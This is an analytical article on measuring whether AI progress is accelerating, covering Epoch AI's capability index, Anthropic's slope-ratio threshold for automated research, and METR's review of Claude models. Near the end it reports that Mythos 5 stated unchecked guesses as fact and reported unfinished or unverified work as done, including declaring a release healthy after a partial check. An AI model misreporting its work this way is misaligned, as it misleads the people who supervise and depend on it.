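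Detecting an acceleration would probably be harder in practice than in the simulation. A feedback loop between AI and AI research may build up gradually, which would make the trend line curve instead of abruptly changing slope. The simulation also had a steady supply of harder benchmarks, which developers don't have.

When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the detector still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there were a 10 percent chance that a real acceleration had begun, and the detector never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 23 percent of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

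### A real break, but probably not from automation

On real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024. The slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before, just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later fitted two lines to the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines outperformed a single line in 80 to 90 percent of resamples, depending on the penalty for extra complexity.

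The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. The 90 percent intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. More than a year of later data was not enough to date the break to within a year.

That interval also ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, although Epoch AI associates the acceleration with them. The mismatch may arise because the two fitted lines had to meet at the break, so a sudden jump in scores could pull the break to an earlier date. Epoch AI avoided this in a newer analysis by fitting reasoning and other models separately. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the other line, equivalent to nearly nine months of progress at the older rate.

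Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each to older data and testing its predictions for the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The five-year forecasts from these curves can differ greatly.

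The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and it showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have deliberately trained their models. A better training method found by people can therefore speed up the index considerably. The 2024 break came so close to the detector's threshold that a slightly lower threshold would have triggered a probably false alarm about automated research.

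### How the choice of dates changes the slope

Because the frontier moves in steps, short periods can give very different slopes. These are calculated from the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data and the November score of Claude Fable 5.2:

| From | To | Growth in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 7 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 21 |
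| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 27 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 17 |

As of April 2026, progress over the latest half-year was three times as fast as over the half-year before. Over the next seven weeks, the rate fell back to 6 points a year. From June until the data ended on 1 September, no model beat Fable 5's score of 162.5, and the frontier fell nearly 3 points behind the trend.

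In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The trend line fitted in September gives about 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. Even if the trend still holds, about one record-setting model in 20 should land above the interval by chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the score within days, which makes a measurement error in one model a less likely explanation. Two models are too few to show whether the slope has changed or the frontier has made a single jump.

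### How Anthropic uses the index

Anthropic uses a version of this test in its safety decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which the company must reconsider the risk from its models. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company now defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because the company wants to catch a feedback loop early, and more researchers or chips could also speed up progress.

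Anthropic previously relied on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not accelerate research much. This stopped working when models began to pass. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview made a small language model train 52 times as fast on average, while a four-fold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic therefore introduced a slope ratio in the model's April 2026 system card, dividing the recent slope of Anthropic's own capability index by the earlier slope.

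That index uses the same equation as the ECI but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and covers about 300 models. The slope ratio uses only Anthropic models that set a new company record. Anthropic argues that the test is useful for ruling out danger, because AI cannot have accelerated progress if progress has not accelerated. That is mostly right, but AI could also be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in training compute. The slope would then stay the same even as the feedback loop began.

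For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Because the range includes ratios both below and above 2, it could not show whether the pace had doubled.

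A model's distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. According to commentators who quote the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which is within the error. Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research.

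Claude Fable 5, released in June, was a better test. It is the general-access version of Mythos 5, which scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected a feedback loop to carry the new model further from the old trend. Instead, Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, and the company concluded that the gains were not compounding.

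The data fit that conclusion but cannot rule out the alternative. The old slope predicts almost exactly the observed rise of 2.4 points in two months. A doubled pace would have produced about 4.7 points, but the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5 alone runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which is wider than the gap between those two rises. Because the models share many benchmarks, the difference between their scores may be more certain than either score, but probably not by enough to tell the two rates apart over two months.

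### Does the jump depend on the benchmarks?

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help estimate the model's score. The company checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a bend in the trend at the time. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot.

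Anthropic's internal scores are also hard to compare with the public ECI, because few models have both kinds of score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the public trend, even though it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Those estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so they are not independent evidence. Fable 5 has a measured public score, which was only half a point above Epoch AI's trend.

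Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the public index. If so, Anthropic's version may be the better guide to research automation. The same model can look like ordinary progress or a large leap, depending on which benchmarks an index includes. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an index made from about fifteen hacking benchmarks puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

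Tracking a single company can also mislead, because a company that is catching up with its rivals will appear to accelerate. On the public index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4.3 points below the frontier trend in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was about 2.2 points below it the following February. By June, Fable 5 had reached the trend. Anthropic's models improved by about 23 points a year over that period, while the frontier improved by 14 points a year and did not speed up. This supports Todd's suggestion that Anthropic may simply have caught up.

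### What caused the jump?

Anthropic couldn't determine the cause of a steeper slope from the slope alone, so it interviewed the people behind the main advances. It concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly with those advances. The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, but outsiders can't check them because the company keeps the details of the advances secret, though it did give external reviewers some further information.

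During the first weeks of internal use, staff also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model carefully carrying out a person's plan.

Todd thinks a one-off increase in training compute is a plausible cause, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Such an increase would make some future progress arrive earlier without speeding up the progress after it. Todd also thinks that models may be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case scores on agent benchmarks could keep accelerating even if AI contributed nothing to research.

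The remaining possibility is that AI made researchers much more productive. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But the company says its overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, because research also needs compute to test ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed.

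How close a company is to the threshold depends heavily on this conversion. A simple version is

speed of progress = (researcher productivity)^λ

where a smaller λ means that compute or other limits hold progress back more. Anthropic's estimate implies λ ≈ 0.19. Todd gives a different conversion, in which a productivity gain of 1.6 times speeds up progress by about 1.2 times, and this implies λ ≈ 0.39.

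| Conversion | Speed-up if staff are 1.6 times as productive | Speed-up if staff are 4 times as productive | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| Todd's | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 6 times |

Under Todd's conversion, a true fourfold productivity gain would put Anthropic fairly close to its threshold. Todd doubts the gain was that large and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimates it at 1.6 times. The survey was informal, and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Both λ and the productivity gain are therefore uncertain, and better benchmark scores would not help measure either.

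### More direct evidence

A developer can also examine how well AI does research. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Staff said its weaknesses included judgement, checking its own work and handling vague week-long tasks.

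An outside group gave Mythos Preview a machine learning problem whose solution was unpublished. It found four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. Mythos Preview missed the remaining one partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and did not test hypotheses enough. The problem had a clear score and fast feedback, so it was well suited to AI.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed 886 examples of everyday use and grouped the failures. The model stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 of them and reported unfinished or unverified work as done in 16. In one case, it reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. These counts measure how much a researcher still has to supervise the work, which a capability index doesn't measure.

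METR also assessed Mythos 5 before release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and wanted more time, harder tests and more information from Anthropic. This outside review supports Anthropic's decision, but METR relied partly on evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

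Anthropic also tracks internal productivity, AI use and research output, but publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, and that the overall effect was well short of a sustained doubling of progress. A published series of such figures would help outsiders more than another capability score, especially if Anthropic measured them the same way for every model.

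### A warning or a confirmation?

The index is better at confirming an acceleration than at warning of one. Anthropic points out that a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. The new model's own contribution appears only in its successors' scores.

Suppose that in January a company begins using a model that doubles the pace of its research. The first model built at the faster pace comes out in April, and detecting the speedup takes another two to three months. That puts detection in June or July, after the company has made about a year's progress in six months. If the company kept its best models private, everyone else would detect the speedup even later.

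Extrapolating the index would not give an earlier warning, because nobody knows what score corresponds to automated research. The relationship between the index and experiment design changed more than threefold in TasteVal, so a correct forecast of the index could still give the wrong date for automated research. Staff surveys and reviews of claimed discoveries could detect the change in January, soon after the company starts using the model, but only the company can carry them out.
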